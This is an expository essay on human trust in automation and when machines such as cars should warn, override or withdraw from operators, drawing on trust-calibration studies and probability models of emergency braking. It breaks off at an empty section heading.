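# Should automation enforce changes in control authority when human trust is miscalibrated?

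## What is control authority, and when is trust in automation misplaced?

Automation in cars, aircraft and industrial plants can take over part of an operator's work, and some of it can act against the operator's wishes. Control authority is the power to determine what the person and machine together do, including whose input prevails when they conflict. Deciding who should hold that power is harder because people often misjudge automation. Some rely on it for jobs it does badly, while others ignore or switch off automation that would do better than they can. A designer who expects these mistakes can inform or warn people, or let the machine change who is in control.

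Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, consider a driver who has not braked although the car ahead is slowing rapidly. The onboard computer detects both facts. It can sound a warning and leave the braking to the driver, or it can apply the emergency brakes. If it brakes, the machine takes authority for a few seconds without the driver's consent at that moment, so the change of authority is enforced. The braking is also an override, because the machine's action replaces the driver's, which here is to do nothing.

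When a driver has not braked, several explanations can fit the same sensor readings. Inagaki and Sheridan suppose that the driver is distracted. But the driver may instead be relying on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, to handle a stop too hard for it. That driver trusts automation too much. Another driver may have mistaken a valid warning for one more false alarm, and so trusts automation too little. The distracted driver may have a sensible opinion of both systems and be looking at a phone. Emergency braking treats all three drivers alike, though distraction is not a problem of trust.

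### Trust and reliance

AI researchers mostly take their definition of trust from one of two papers, according to *Trust Us*, an analysis of how the field uses the word. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define it as an intention, a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. *Trust Us* supposes that a person forms this intention by weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. The attitude is more useful for questions about authority, because a person can do the right thing with a mistaken attitude or the wrong thing with a correct one.

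Reliance is the observable act of letting automation do a task. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance, so judging operators' trust only by what they do will sometimes be wrong. An operator may trust a system but not use it because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) point out in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* that operators under very heavy workload tend to rely on an automated assistant even if they do not trust it.

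Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do in a given situation. Overtrust exceeds that level, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of it. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of undertrust is paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* applies the same terms to AI agents that advise people under time pressure.

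Trust has to match the automation's capability for each function at each moment, which Lee and See call specificity. A driver who trusts the car about the right amount on average may still overtrust its cruise control and undertrust its emergency brake, and both errors can matter within the same few seconds.

### Comparing the machine with the person

To say that someone trusts a machine too much, one needs a standard. The obvious standard is the machine's own performance: a person overtrusts if they put its success rate higher than it is. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, start there and then bring in the person's own skill, because nobody can easily measure an estimate inside someone's head. In their setting a user faces a series of tasks and either hands each one to the machine or does it by hand. Four quantities describe the situation:

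- P_auto is the probability that the machine succeeds at the task.
- P_trust is the user's estimate of P_auto.
- P_man is the probability that the user succeeds by hand.
- P̂_man is the user's estimate of P_man, in other words self-confidence.

Overtrust and undertrust are then pairs of inequalities, and both halves of a pair must hold:

- Overtrust: P_trust > P̂_man and P_man > P_auto
- Undertrust: P_trust < P̂_man and P_man < P_auto

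A user overtrusts a machine by wrongly thinking it is better at the task than they are, and undertrusts it by wrongly thinking it is worse. If people pick whichever option they think is more likely to succeed, then a user who hands over the task rates the machine's chance of success (P_trust) above their own (P̂_man). These choices don't show which success rate is really higher, so the real rates have to be estimated separately. Okamura and Yamada suggest using models of the machine's sensors and algorithms to estimate its success rate (P_auto), and task conditions or trial runs to estimate the user's (P_man).

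Two hypothetical cases illustrate what the second standard changes. Suppose a machine succeeds 85% of the time, but its user believes it succeeds 95% of the time. If the user would succeed only 70% of the time by hand, and knows this, handing over the task is still the right choice, so it is not overtrust under Okamura and Yamada's definition. Now suppose another user correctly believes that a machine succeeds 80% of the time. This user would succeed 90% of the time by hand but believes the figure is 70%, and so hands over a task they would do better themselves. This is overtrust under the definition, even though the user judges the machine accurately. Their mistake is about their own skill, so a display of the machine's reliability would give them no new information.

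The definitions assume that people hand work to a machine because they think it is more likely to succeed. People also do so for other reasons, such as speed or a lighter workload. A driver may switch on cruise control to rest a leg without judging it the better driver. Okamura and Yamada acknowledge this and propose multiplying P_man by a factor that is below 1 for someone who would rather not do the task by hand and above 1 for someone who would. This adjusts the calculation, but someone still has to determine the factor. The distracted driver raises a different problem, because that driver never chose between the machine and themselves, so we can't infer anything about trust from the failure to brake.

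### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Ability, authority, control and responsibility usually go together, but not in the braking case. Ability means having the skill, information and time to do a task. Authority is permission to do it, control is actually doing it, and responsibility is having to answer for the result. The distracted driver has the authority and responsibility but temporarily lacks the ability, and nobody is controlling the brakes. The car has the ability but lacks the authority, unless its designers granted it beforehand.

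A reasonable rule is that no person or machine should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. A machine that can brake hard despite having poor sensors breaks this rule, and so does holding a person responsible for actions they had no power to stop. Inagaki and Sheridan similarly write that when an operator had far too little time to act, it may be unwise to hold them responsible just because the design gave them all the authority.

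How much trust a machine deserves also depends on its authority. Hobbs and colleagues adopt a definition of trustworthiness as a system's real competence, given the extent of its authority and the consequences of what it might do. By this definition, the same detection software could be trustworthy enough to sound a buzzer but not to stop a car on a motorway.

The authority to change who may act is separate from the authority to act. A designer can reserve it for the person, let the machine propose a change, or let the machine carry one out. Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish human-initiated from machine-initiated trading of authority. In machine-initiated trading, the machine determines whether a change is needed and when it happens, and the person is temporarily not in command. This is hard to reconcile with the common principle that the human keeps final authority.

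Trading control means passing it from one party to the other, as when one pilot hands the aircraft to a colleague. The danger is that each party may act as though the other had control. If the driver believes that the car will brake and the software leaves braking to the driver, nobody brakes. Sharing control means that both act on the same control at once. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* traces the idea to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who described a human and automation working on the same task at the same time. For example, when a driver and a motor can both turn the steering wheel, the driver can feel what the automation is doing. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) note in *Haptic shared control* that design guidelines commonly call for this kind of continuous communication and for the human to keep final authority.

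### From a display to withdrawal

The mildest remedy for misplaced trust is a continuous display, such as a gauge of how reliable the automation is under present conditions. It helps only if people look at it and interpret it correctly. A prompt or warning appears at a chosen moment. Okamura and Yamada tested one form, the trust calibration cue, which appears only when a user's choices suggest that their trust is miscalibrated. None of these remedies transfers control, so the person still decides what to do.

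Inagaki and Sheridan describe a driver who is about to change lanes without noticing a faster car approaching from behind in the next lane. Under soft protection, the steering wheel becomes slightly stiffer than usual, but the driver can still change lanes by applying more force. Under hard protection, the driver's steering has no effect for a while, no matter how much force they apply. Emergency braking is soft if the driver can cancel it and hard if they can't.

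Withdrawal means the machine stops offering automation, for a time or for the rest of a session, so the person must do the task. It is one of the more forceful measures because the person cannot override it. Unlike hard protection, which leaves the person with less control than they wanted, withdrawal leaves them with more.

Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, recommends layering several of these remedies in a single car. The car first helps the driver perceive the situation, then alerts the driver if their behaviour does not fit it, and acts by itself if the mismatch continues or little time remains.

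### Opposite errors, opposite changes

Overtrust and undertrust call for enforced changes in opposite directions. A person who overtrusts the automation has given it a task they would do better themselves, so the automation has to withdraw and return the task to them. If they undertrust it, they are keeping a task the automation would do better, so it has to take over against their wishes. The direction depends on how P_man compares with P_auto. If the designer gets that comparison backwards, the enforced change gives the task to the party that is worse at it.

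The right change in control authority also depends on how much time is left. Ten minutes before the emergency, the right change for the driver who overtrusts cruise control would have been to withdraw it and make them drive. A second or two before a collision, handing the car back would be about the worst thing to do, since a driver who has stopped watching the road is very unlikely to brake in time. The machine then needs to act, even though the driver's trust in it is just as misplaced as before.

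### Correcting the outcome and correcting the trust

Even if a car brakes in time to prevent a crash, the driver's trust in it may still be miscalibrated. Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a loop in which trust affects whether people use automation, use affects what they see of it, and what they see affects their trust. Okamura and Yamada point out that people recalibrate only on new evidence, which they don't get until they change what they do. This is an argument for enforced changes in control, because they alter what happens whether or not the person was ready to alter it.

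The resulting evidence, however, may be poor or misleading. Inagaki describes how a driver who overtrusts the car may conclude, after it saves them, that the system has responded perfectly to every event so far and will therefore take care of whatever comes. When the car blocks a lane change, the driver sees no collision, whether the block was necessary or a mistake. Withdrawing automation makes people work by hand, which teaches them something about their own skill but stops them from observing the automation. Lee and See suggest that this may be one reason why trust does not fully recover after unreliable automation improves. Emergency systems also act too rarely for an ordinary driver to form an accurate picture of them.

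Inagaki doubts that overtrust in emergency braking would do much harm. He argues that the braking lasts only a few seconds, that a driver can do nothing useful with the time saved, and that few people would risk their lives on a system they could not correct if it went wrong. Japanese regulators worried that drivers would stop paying attention to traffic if the car performed every safety action for them. At the time of Inagaki's paper, the system was meant to reduce the damage of a collision, not to avoid one. Inagaki gives no data to support his argument, and it addresses the seconds of braking better than the inattentive driving that might come before them.

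Conversely, information can improve the calibration of trust without changing behaviour much. In a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke, telling users about an expert system helped them calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice, according to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023).

Designers may need to correct people's misplaced trust even when the machine can intervene. In Inagaki and Sheridan's analysis, sensors can miss hazards, so even hard protection cannot prevent every accident. A driver who still believes that cruise control handles hard stops will also count on it again the next day, possibly in a car without emergency braking.

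## Can showing people information correct misplaced trust?

A car could show its driver that cruise control can't handle hard stops and let the driver decide how to respond. If this worked reliably, designers would have little reason to consider overrides or withdrawal. It worked in several simulator experiments, but in others people saw accurate information and behaved as before.

### Displays that follow the automation's limits

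An operator who knows only that a system is right 80% of the time can't tell whether its current advice is wrong. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly a motion simulator with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence.

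Each pilot flew 28 approaches. Those with the updated reading had significantly fewer ice-related stalls (sudden losses of lift) and estimated the network's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if it wasn't helping. So the display improved the pilots' actions as well as their beliefs, whereas Bauhs and Cooke's information about an expert system had mainly affected beliefs.

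The usefulness of such a display depends on how accurately the machine estimates its own confidence. If the network had been wrong but confident, the display would have shown the pilots a high reading when they needed a low one.

Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, tested a similar idea with drivers. Their cruise control kept a 1.5-second gap behind the car ahead but could use only about a third of the car's braking power. A small dashboard screen showed a yellow shape whose size and position depended on the gap, the closing speed and the time left before a collision. The shape was a triangle like a yield sign while the driver was closing in on the car ahead, and became a trapezoid when that car pulled away. Dashed lines marked the point where cruise control would reach its braking limit. In rain, which weakened the radar, the yellow faded towards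 grey. The shape froze whenever the radar lost the car ahead.

Twenty-four drivers took part, some with the display and some without. In heavy traffic, the car ahead repeatedly braked harder than cruise control could match. Drivers with the display braked sooner and more often and had no collisions, while those without it had five. The statistical test comparing collisions (p = 0.025) treats the five as independent, which they may not be if one driver had several. Both groups had heard beforehand what the braking limit was, and the display also showed, moment by moment, how close the car was to that limit.

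In rain, the display had no significant effect on braking. Drivers in both groups could see the rain without any display and tended not to use cruise control in it, so they encountered few sensor failures and braked in response to only 46 of them.

Another of Seppelt and Lee's analyses is less encouraging than the collision count. In traffic, drivers with the display took over early more often than the other drivers did, but they made about as many late, unsafe switches. The researchers sorted 163 switches from cruise control to manual driving into eight clusters, using measures such as the time left before a collision. Drivers with the display made 16 of the 22 switches in the two clusters of early, safe switches in traffic, and 35 of the 66 in the two clusters of late, unsafe ones.

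The drivers also had far more practice with failures than anyone gets on the road. A driver who left cruise control on met 44 failures, most of them mild, in 12 minutes of heavy traffic. This gave the driver many chances to learn what a yellow triangle means, but someone whose car reaches its braking limit twice a year would have to learn it some other way.

*Keeping the driver in the loop* (Seppelt and Lee, 2019) compared continuous feedback with discrete warnings in a study of 48 drivers. Drivers with continuous feedback relied on cruise control more appropriately than those who received only discrete warnings, responded to failures proactively more often, and understood the system better. This may be because a warning gives drivers one piece of evidence when they have little time to think about it, while a continuous display also lets them watch the system when it is working normally.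 Some designers prefer to show information only when automation fails, because a constantly moving display may distract the driver.

### When people don't act on the gauge

Okamura and Yamada obtained a much less favourable result for continuous displays. Their participants used their own computers to fly a simulated drone over a road and look for potholes at a series of checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they clicked "Auto" to let the drone inspect the road or "Manual" to examine the image and report on it themselves. Okamura and Yamada told them that people succeed about 75% of the time by hand, and that the drone was very reliable but its reliability could vary with the weather.

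For the first six checkpoints, the weather was fine and the drone was right 90% of the time. Then a thunderstorm began, with sound effects and poor visibility, and the drone's success rate fell to 50%, so it could hardly tell a pothole from undamaged road. A gauge in the corner of the screen showed the drone's reliability throughout, including the drop.

The software decided whether a participant overtrusted the drone from their clicks. It flagged a checkpoint if the participant chose "Auto" while manual inspection was more likely to succeed (P_man > P_auto). It then applied this rule to the current checkpoint, i, from the third checkpoint onwards, with OT equal to 1 for a flagged checkpoint and 0 otherwise:

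- Overtrust at i: OT[i] = 1 and OT[i−2] + OT[i−1] ≥ 1

This means the participant had just made a poor choice and at least one other at the previous two checkpoints. The software assumed that people would do better than the drone in the storm and worse in fine weather, rather than measuring each participant's skill. That assumption was correct on average. Manual inspections were right 81% of the time in fine weather and 86% in the storm.

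Okamura and Yamada randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group had only the gauge. Each of the other four also received one type of trust calibration cue whenever the software inferred overtrust: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or a text balloon with the words "This choice might not be a good idea." Okamura and Yamada call the balloon a verbal cue, although it was written rather than spoken. The cue came just after the participant had clicked to make a choice.

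| Group | People | Manual choices, fine weather | Manual choices, storm | Sensitivity (d′), storm | Correct inspections, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge only | 28 | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Red triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Text balloon | 29 | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 19 | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |

Participants with only the gauge hardly changed their behaviour, although they could see the gauge fall and hear the thunder. Their manual choices rose from 15% to 22%, which is not a significant increase. Manual choices rose significantly in all four groups with cues. But when Okamura and Yamada compared the groups during the storm, only the text balloon produced significantly more manual choices than the gauge alone. The red triangle group's rise from 11% to 37% is therefore weaker evidence than it looks,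 because that group started lower and did not end significantly above the group without a cue.

The text balloon was also the only cue that significantly improved sensitivity over the gauge alone. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the person and drone together distinguished roads with potholes from roads without them, apart from any general tendency to report potholes. Guessing gives a value of zero. The percentage of correct inspections did not differ significantly among the five groups, though it was highest in the text group, at 72%.

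Even with the text balloon, participants left 37% of their storm inspections to a drone whose accuracy was close to chance. If they had done all of them by hand, at the 86% success rate of the manual inspections, their overall success rate in storms would have risen by roughly another 14 percentage points. That estimate may be somewhat high, because the people who chose to inspect by hand may have been better at it.

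There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. First, Okamura and Yamada excluded 78 of the 194 participants because they had steered the drone away from the checkpoints and run out of time. Participants were assigned to groups at random, but the groups, which ended with 18 and 29 members, may have lost different kinds of people and so no longer been comparable. Second, some of the apparent overtrust may have been hurry. Participants had 510 seconds to inspect 22 checkpoints, but doing everything by hand would have taken about 550, based on Okamura and Yamada's estimates of 15 seconds per inspection and 10 seconds to fly to the next checkpoint. Hurry can't explain the difference between the text balloon and the gauge, though, because both groups had the same deadline.

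In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) relaxed the deadline to 20 minutes and also tested undertrust. Seventy people inspected 24 checkpoints in three blocks of eight. The weather went from fine to stormy and back for some, and from stormy to fine and back for others. About half received the text balloon when they relied on the drone too much or too little, and the rest had only the gauge.

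The first experiment's result held among people who began in fine weather. With the gauge alone, their manual choices did not rise significantly when the storm came (23% to 28%). With the balloon, manual choices rose from 19% to 50%, then fell to 22% when the weather cleared. But among people who began in a storm and had only the gauge, manual choices rose significantly without any cue, from 32% in fine weather to 63% in the second storm.

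This last group complicates the claim that continuous information fails. Okamura and Yamada suggest that people in the first experiment noticed the gauge but did not have time to learn how its movements related to the drone's performance. People who had already been through one storm and one clear spell had more opportunity to learn this, and Seppelt and Lee's drivers, who had experienced dozens of failures, had even more. People may need this kind of experience before a display affects their choices, and an operator facing a rare failure for the first time does not have it.

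The balloon also helped with undertrust. Among people who began in the storm, the group with the balloon made significantly fewer manual choices when the weather cleared, down from 45% to 22%. The fall in the group without it, from 46% to 32%, was not significant. However, in a separate trial in fine weather, people succeeded 83% of the time by hand, against the drone's 88%, so refusing the drone's help lowered a participant's success rate by only about five percentage points. A harder test would be whether the balloon helps when people reject automation that performs far better than they do.

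### From seeing to acting in time

Accurate information prevents an accident only if the person sees it, understands it, believes it matters now, decides correctly and acts in time. Overtrust makes several of these steps less likely. For example, a driver who is sure that the car can handle the situation has little reason to check a display that shows its limits.

Even conscientious drivers can miss a visual warning. Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, describe two production cars in which a steering-wheel symbol turned from green to grey when the steering assistance stopped working properly. If no sound accompanies the change, a driver who is watching the road, as they should be, will notice it only by chance or when the car drifts. According to Gaspar, Shull and colleagues (2019), in *Using Human-Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated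 Vehicles*, some drivers quickly prioritize a secondary task over driving and then pay little attention to the automation's warnings.

A driver can also look at a display and draw the wrong conclusion. Carsten and Martens argue that a Tesla screen showing the surrounding cars and lane markings in detail was better suited to building trust than to preparing drivers to intervene. To find a fault, the driver would have to compare the screen with the road and notice something missing from the screen. The many things the car has detected correctly are reassuring, and looking at them takes the driver's eyes off the road.

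In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Stanton, Eriksson and colleagues tested how much a display can help drivers understand a situation and decide what to do. Twenty-five drivers played a game on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself at 110 km/h. About every two minutes the car came up behind a slow vehicle, and 12 seconds before it would have hit it, the seat vibrated to tell the driver to take over. In half of these cases the driver could safely overtake. In the other half a group of fast cars was about to pass in the next lane, so the driver had to brake and wait.

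Each driver experienced four versions of the request. One was the vibration alone. The other three added an image that appeared to lie on the road: a blue sphere around the slow vehicle; a green "carpet" if the next lane was free or a red barrier if it was not; or an arrow pointing left for a lane change and backwards for braking.

| Request | Waited when the lane was occupied | Overtook in time when it was free | Braked although it was free |
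|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration alone | 77% | 96% | 12% |
| With sphere | 79% | 87% | 33% |
| With carpet | 85% | 100% | 3% |
| With arrow | 84% | 100% | 7% |

The sphere showed drivers where the problem was but not what to do about it, and they braked unnecessarily almost three times as often as with vibration alone. Stanton and colleagues suggest that drivers found the sphere unclear or took it as a sign of danger. The carpet and the arrow helped drivers choose better between braking and changing lanes, which was the choice they were designed to address. Okamura and Yamada's text balloon also referred directly to the person's choice, and it outperformed an equally visible red triangle.

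Even so, when the next lane was occupied and the display showed a red barrier along it, drivers pulled out in front of the fast cars in 11 of 75 cases, compared with 17 of 75 with vibration alone. The information was always correct, and the drivers had seen each display explained with a picture. Stanton and colleagues wonder whether a more authoritative display, such as one with speech, would get more drivers to comply.

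The images did not make drivers' first reactions faster. With all four versions of the display, drivers typically looked up after about 1.5 seconds and had a hand on the wheel after about 2. This is unsurprising, because every version began with the same vibration, and a driver who is still looking at a tablet can't use an image on the road. The timing of later actions did change. When the lane was free, the median time to complete the lane change fell from 7 seconds with vibration alone to 5.5 with the carpet or the arrow. When it was occupied, the median time to start braking ranged from 3.6 seconds with vibration alone to 3.0 with the arrow.

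Those gains are useful when drivers have 12 seconds to take over, but with only 2 seconds, the typical driver in this experiment would barely have touched the wheel. Stanton and colleagues summarise an earlier review, which found that drivers took a median of 2.5 seconds to resume control in urgent situations, and in some cases up to 15 seconds. They add that designing for the average driver leaves out a large part of the population, because some people are so much slower than the median.

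Drivers can still expect an automated car to avoid a hazard after being told its limits, even when they are looking at the hazard. Victor and colleagues showed this on a test track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). Drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for about half an hour, until a vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders during the drive were effective at keeping drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it, despite the reminders and explicit instructions about the system's limits. The figure combines both kinds of obstacle, and drivers might reasonably worry less about hitting a bag.

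These drivers had been warned before setting off that the car could fail, and they could see the obstacle in front of it. But after half an hour of faultless driving, they apparently did not expect this car to fail to deal with this obstacle, so better information about the obstacle would not have helped them much. The half hour of good performance was also evidence, and they gave it more weight than the warning. Carsten and Martens mention a more extreme case, in which people fell asleep in automated cars on test tracks although they had been warned that the system might fail.

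New information is a poor remedy for misplaced trust in an emergency. The driver has to abandon an expectation and take the correct action within a few seconds, and some drivers will fail at one or the other however good the display is. Whether the car should act instead depends partly on how likely the driver is to heed a warning. Information does more good earlier, when a driver who sees that cruise control is near its limit can switch it off before anything goes wrong. The display made the most difference at this earlier stage in Seppelt and Lee's traffic drives.

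### Sight, speech, sound and touch

Driving occupies the eyes, so signals to other senses attract attention more easily. Stanton and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which drivers reacted faster to sounds and vibrations than to visual requests to take over, and slightly faster still to a sound and a vibration together. But vibrations are bad at conveying anything complicated. They recommend using sounds or vibrations to get the driver's attention, and images or spoken messages to explain the situation.

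Their own experiment followed this division of labour, since the seat vibrated in every condition. The results therefore show what images add to a vibration, but not whether an image alone would have made drivers look up. A driver absorbed in a game might well have missed it.

Okamura and Yamada used a falling tone to suggest low confidence, but participants who heard it did not choose manual inspection significantly more often in the storm than those with only the gauge. Noise from the drone and the thunder may have drowned out the tone. Another possible reason is that a tone, like a red triangle, leaves the person to work out what it refers to.

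The "verbal cue" that Okamura and Yamada tested was a text balloon, and they did not test the same sentence spoken aloud. The balloon's success is evidence that words can work better than symbols on a screen the person is already looking at. Speech would reach a driver who was looking elsewhere, but a driver with 2 seconds left can't wait for a sentence to finish.

Continuous feedback on cruise control seems to work best when it is both visual and auditory. In their 2019 study, Seppelt and Lee found that a combined display performed better than a visual or an auditory one alone. They also caution that such displays require visual and mental effort from drivers, and that the amount depends on the senses used and how complex the display is. Drivers could easily end up wanting to turn off a sound that constantly changes with the distance to the next car.

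### Confidence and explanations in AI advice

People who take advice from AI systems usually have longer to think than drivers do, and they are already looking at a screen, so they should have less trouble seeing the information and acting on it in time. But they may still not understand it, or may not be able to do any better than the system when its confidence is low.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked participants to predict whether a person's income exceeded a certain amount, with the help of a model's prediction. When participants could see the model's confidence, they followed it more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, as people with calibrated trust should. But their decisions did not become more accurate. Zhang and colleagues point out that accuracy also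 depends on whether people know something that can make up for the model's errors.

In Okamura and Yamada's terms, a confidence display shows people when the automation's chance of success (P_auto) is low. This helps them only if their own chance of success (P_man) is higher in those cases. In the drone task, P_man was 86% and P_auto was 50% in such cases, because the storm hampered the drone but not the participants. If the cases that are hard for a model are equally hard for its user, the user gains nothing by rejecting the model's advice, even after judging its reliability perfectly.

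An explanation that supports the system's answer gives users another reason to accept it, which can make excessive trust worse. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) therefore tested explanations that varied with the user's trust. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses, both with advice from an AI assistant. The assistant added an explanation supporting its answer when a participant's trust was low, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%.

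Like the trust calibration cue, this method depends on an estimate of the person's current trust, and it does harm if that estimate is wrong. A cautious doctor who is shown reasons against a correct answer could be persuaded to reject it. But the doctor can still reconsider, consult a colleague or look at the patient again, so showing those reasons by mistake need not lead to a wrong diagnosis.

Srinivasan and Thomason also found that forced pauses reduced overreliance when users' trust was high. A pause gives users no new facts but prevents them from accepting advice immediately. This is an enforced change of authority, though a very mild one because users still make the decision.

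For slow choices like these, designers should try information first, particularly if it appears when the person is choosing poorly and refers to the choice in plain words. But it won't persuade everyone. Some participants kept sending a nearly useless drone to inspect the road despite a gauge, a thunderstorm and a written hint. The designer then has to decide whether the remaining errors are serious enough to justify a firmer measure, such as withholding the advice, and in a pothole survey they may well not be.

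## When does acting for a person prevent more harm than warning them?

A car that detects an emergency can just warn the driver or take the firmer measure of braking itself. Inagaki and Sheridan compare the two with a small probability model in which the car's computer can be wrong about both the traffic and the driver. They apply it to drivers who fail to take a necessary action, such as braking, and to drivers who start an unsafe one, such as changing lanes in front of a faster car.

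### A driver who has not braked

The computer first judges whether the traffic is unsafe. If it is, the computer checks whether the driver is braking, and it steps in only if the driver is not. In the notation, quotation marks distinguish the computer's judgement from the truth:

- U and S mean that the traffic really is unsafe or safe.
- A and NA mean that the driver really is taking the needed action (here, braking) or taking no action.
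- "U", "S", "A" and "NA" are the computer's judgements of the same things.
- P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer judges the traffic unsafe when it is unsafe. The other probabilities work the same way, so P("U"|S) is the chance that it misreads safe traffic as unsafe.
- P(IA|warning) is the probability that the driver initiates the action (IA) after a warning. It is called h below, for "heeded".

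Suppose the traffic is unsafe and the driver is not braking. The computer responds only if it judges both facts correctly. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that its two kinds of error are independent, so the probabilities multiply. A warning also needs the driver to respond, which adds a third factor:

- Accident prevented by braking: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)
- Accident prevented by warning: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × h

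Since h can't be more than 1, braking prevents at least as many accidents as a warning from the same sensors, however poor those sensors are.

To illustrate with invented numbers, let P("U"|U) be 0.95, P("NA"|NA) be 0.98 and h be 0.7. Automatic braking then prevents 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1% of the accidents, and warning prevents 0.7 times as many, or 65.2%. The remaining 6.9% happen under either scheme because the computer fails to detect the danger or wrongly detects braking by the driver.

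Misplaced trust affects this comparison by changing h, the share of warnings the driver heeds. Trusting cruise control too much or the warning too little lowers h, as does distraction. If a driver heeds 95% of warnings, automatic braking would prevent less than five percentage points more of the accidents than warnings would.

Crash records support the ranking. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which car manufacturers and US regulators pool data, studied 12 million police-reported crashes. The Taipei Times (2022) reported that cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars with neither, while cars with only the warning had 16% fewer. If both groups of cars had equally good sensors and braking always worked, these figures would imply that drivers heeded about a third of warnings (16/49). This estimate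 is rough because cars with only a warning may have had older sensors, but it suggests that 0.7 could overstate how well warnings work.

### The price of braking wrongly

The sensors that detect emergencies are sometimes wrong. The car may brake when the driver is already braking, with probability P("U"|U) × P("NA"|A). This should be rare, because a car can easily detect whether its driver is pressing the brake pedal. When it does happen, the driver may notice only slightly stronger braking than expected.

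The more serious mistake is braking in safe traffic, a false intervention that enforces a change of authority when none is needed. When the driver is not braking, its probability is P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA), the same as that of a false warning. Inagaki and Sheridan note that wrong braking does more harm than a false warning, because another car may hit the braking car from behind, but they don't quantify that harm. An earlier paper, *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000), provides a way to do so. It compares a human and a machine by expected value, using the probabilities of misses and false alarms, the harms and benefits of each outcome, and how often failures occur.

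Suppose that 100 of a million occasions on which the driver is not braking are unsafe. With the numbers above, automatic braking prevents about 93 accidents and warning prevents about 65, a difference of 28. If the computer misreads 1% of the 999,900 safe occasions, the car either brakes wrongly about 9,800 times or gives about 9,800 false warnings, depending on the scheme.

| Safe occasions misread as unsafe | Wrong brakings per million occasions | Extra accidents prevented by braking | Break-even cost ratio |
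|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,799 | 28 | 351 |
| 0.1% | 980 | 28 | 35 |
| 0.01% | 98 | 28 | 3.5 |

The last column is the second divided by the third. It shows how large the harm from an accident must be, as a multiple of the extra harm from a wrong braking over a false warning, for braking to be the better policy. At a misreading rate of 1%, automatic braking does more harm overall than a warning if more than about one wrong braking in 350 causes an accident as bad as those the system prevents. At 0.01%, more than one in four would have to do so.

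The same calculation works for any numbers. Let q be the share of occasions that are unsafe, L the cost of an accident, and D the extra cost of a wrong braking over a false warning. Braking is better when:

L / D > [(1 − q) / q] × [P("U"|S) / P("U"|U)] × [1 / (1 − h)]

P("NA"|NA) cancels out because it affects correct and wrong brakings equally. The first factor is large whenever emergencies are rare, and a designer can do little about it. The second is the quality of the sensors. The third grows as drivers become more responsive, and for a driver who heeds nearly every warning, almost no accident cost is high enough to justify the false interventions.

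A designer can also apply the test to each alarm separately. Let p be the probability that an alarm is genuine, and β the harm from wrongly failing to brake divided by the harm from wrongly braking. The car should brake if p exceeds 1/(1 + β). Because a warning would have prevented some of the accidents, β here is (1 − h) × L/D. If the harm from an accident is 1,000 times the extra harm from wrongly braking, β is 300 and the threshold is about 0.3%. At a misreading rate of 1%, only 0.9% of alarms are genuine, but the car should still brake. If the ratio is only 100, the threshold rises to 3.2% and the car should just warn the driver.

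*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses the same threshold for software that decides whether to keep a donated kidney in the usual sequence of offers or route it outside that sequence. With β set to 0.5, as in the paper's reported results, the software must be at least two-thirds sure before it keeps the kidney in sequence. Emergency braking can have a far lower threshold because failing to brake can do much more harm than braking unnecessarily.

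These sums leave out the burden of switching control. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) includes it for the opposite change, when a person takes control from a robot. When switching burdens both sides equally, intervention becomes worthwhile once the person's propensity to override reaches 0.5. That threshold rises if taking over requires a lot of mental effort. Automatic braking saves the driver this effort at first, but a few seconds later the driver has to resume control of a car that may have stopped on a motorway.

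### Braking can wait longer than a warning

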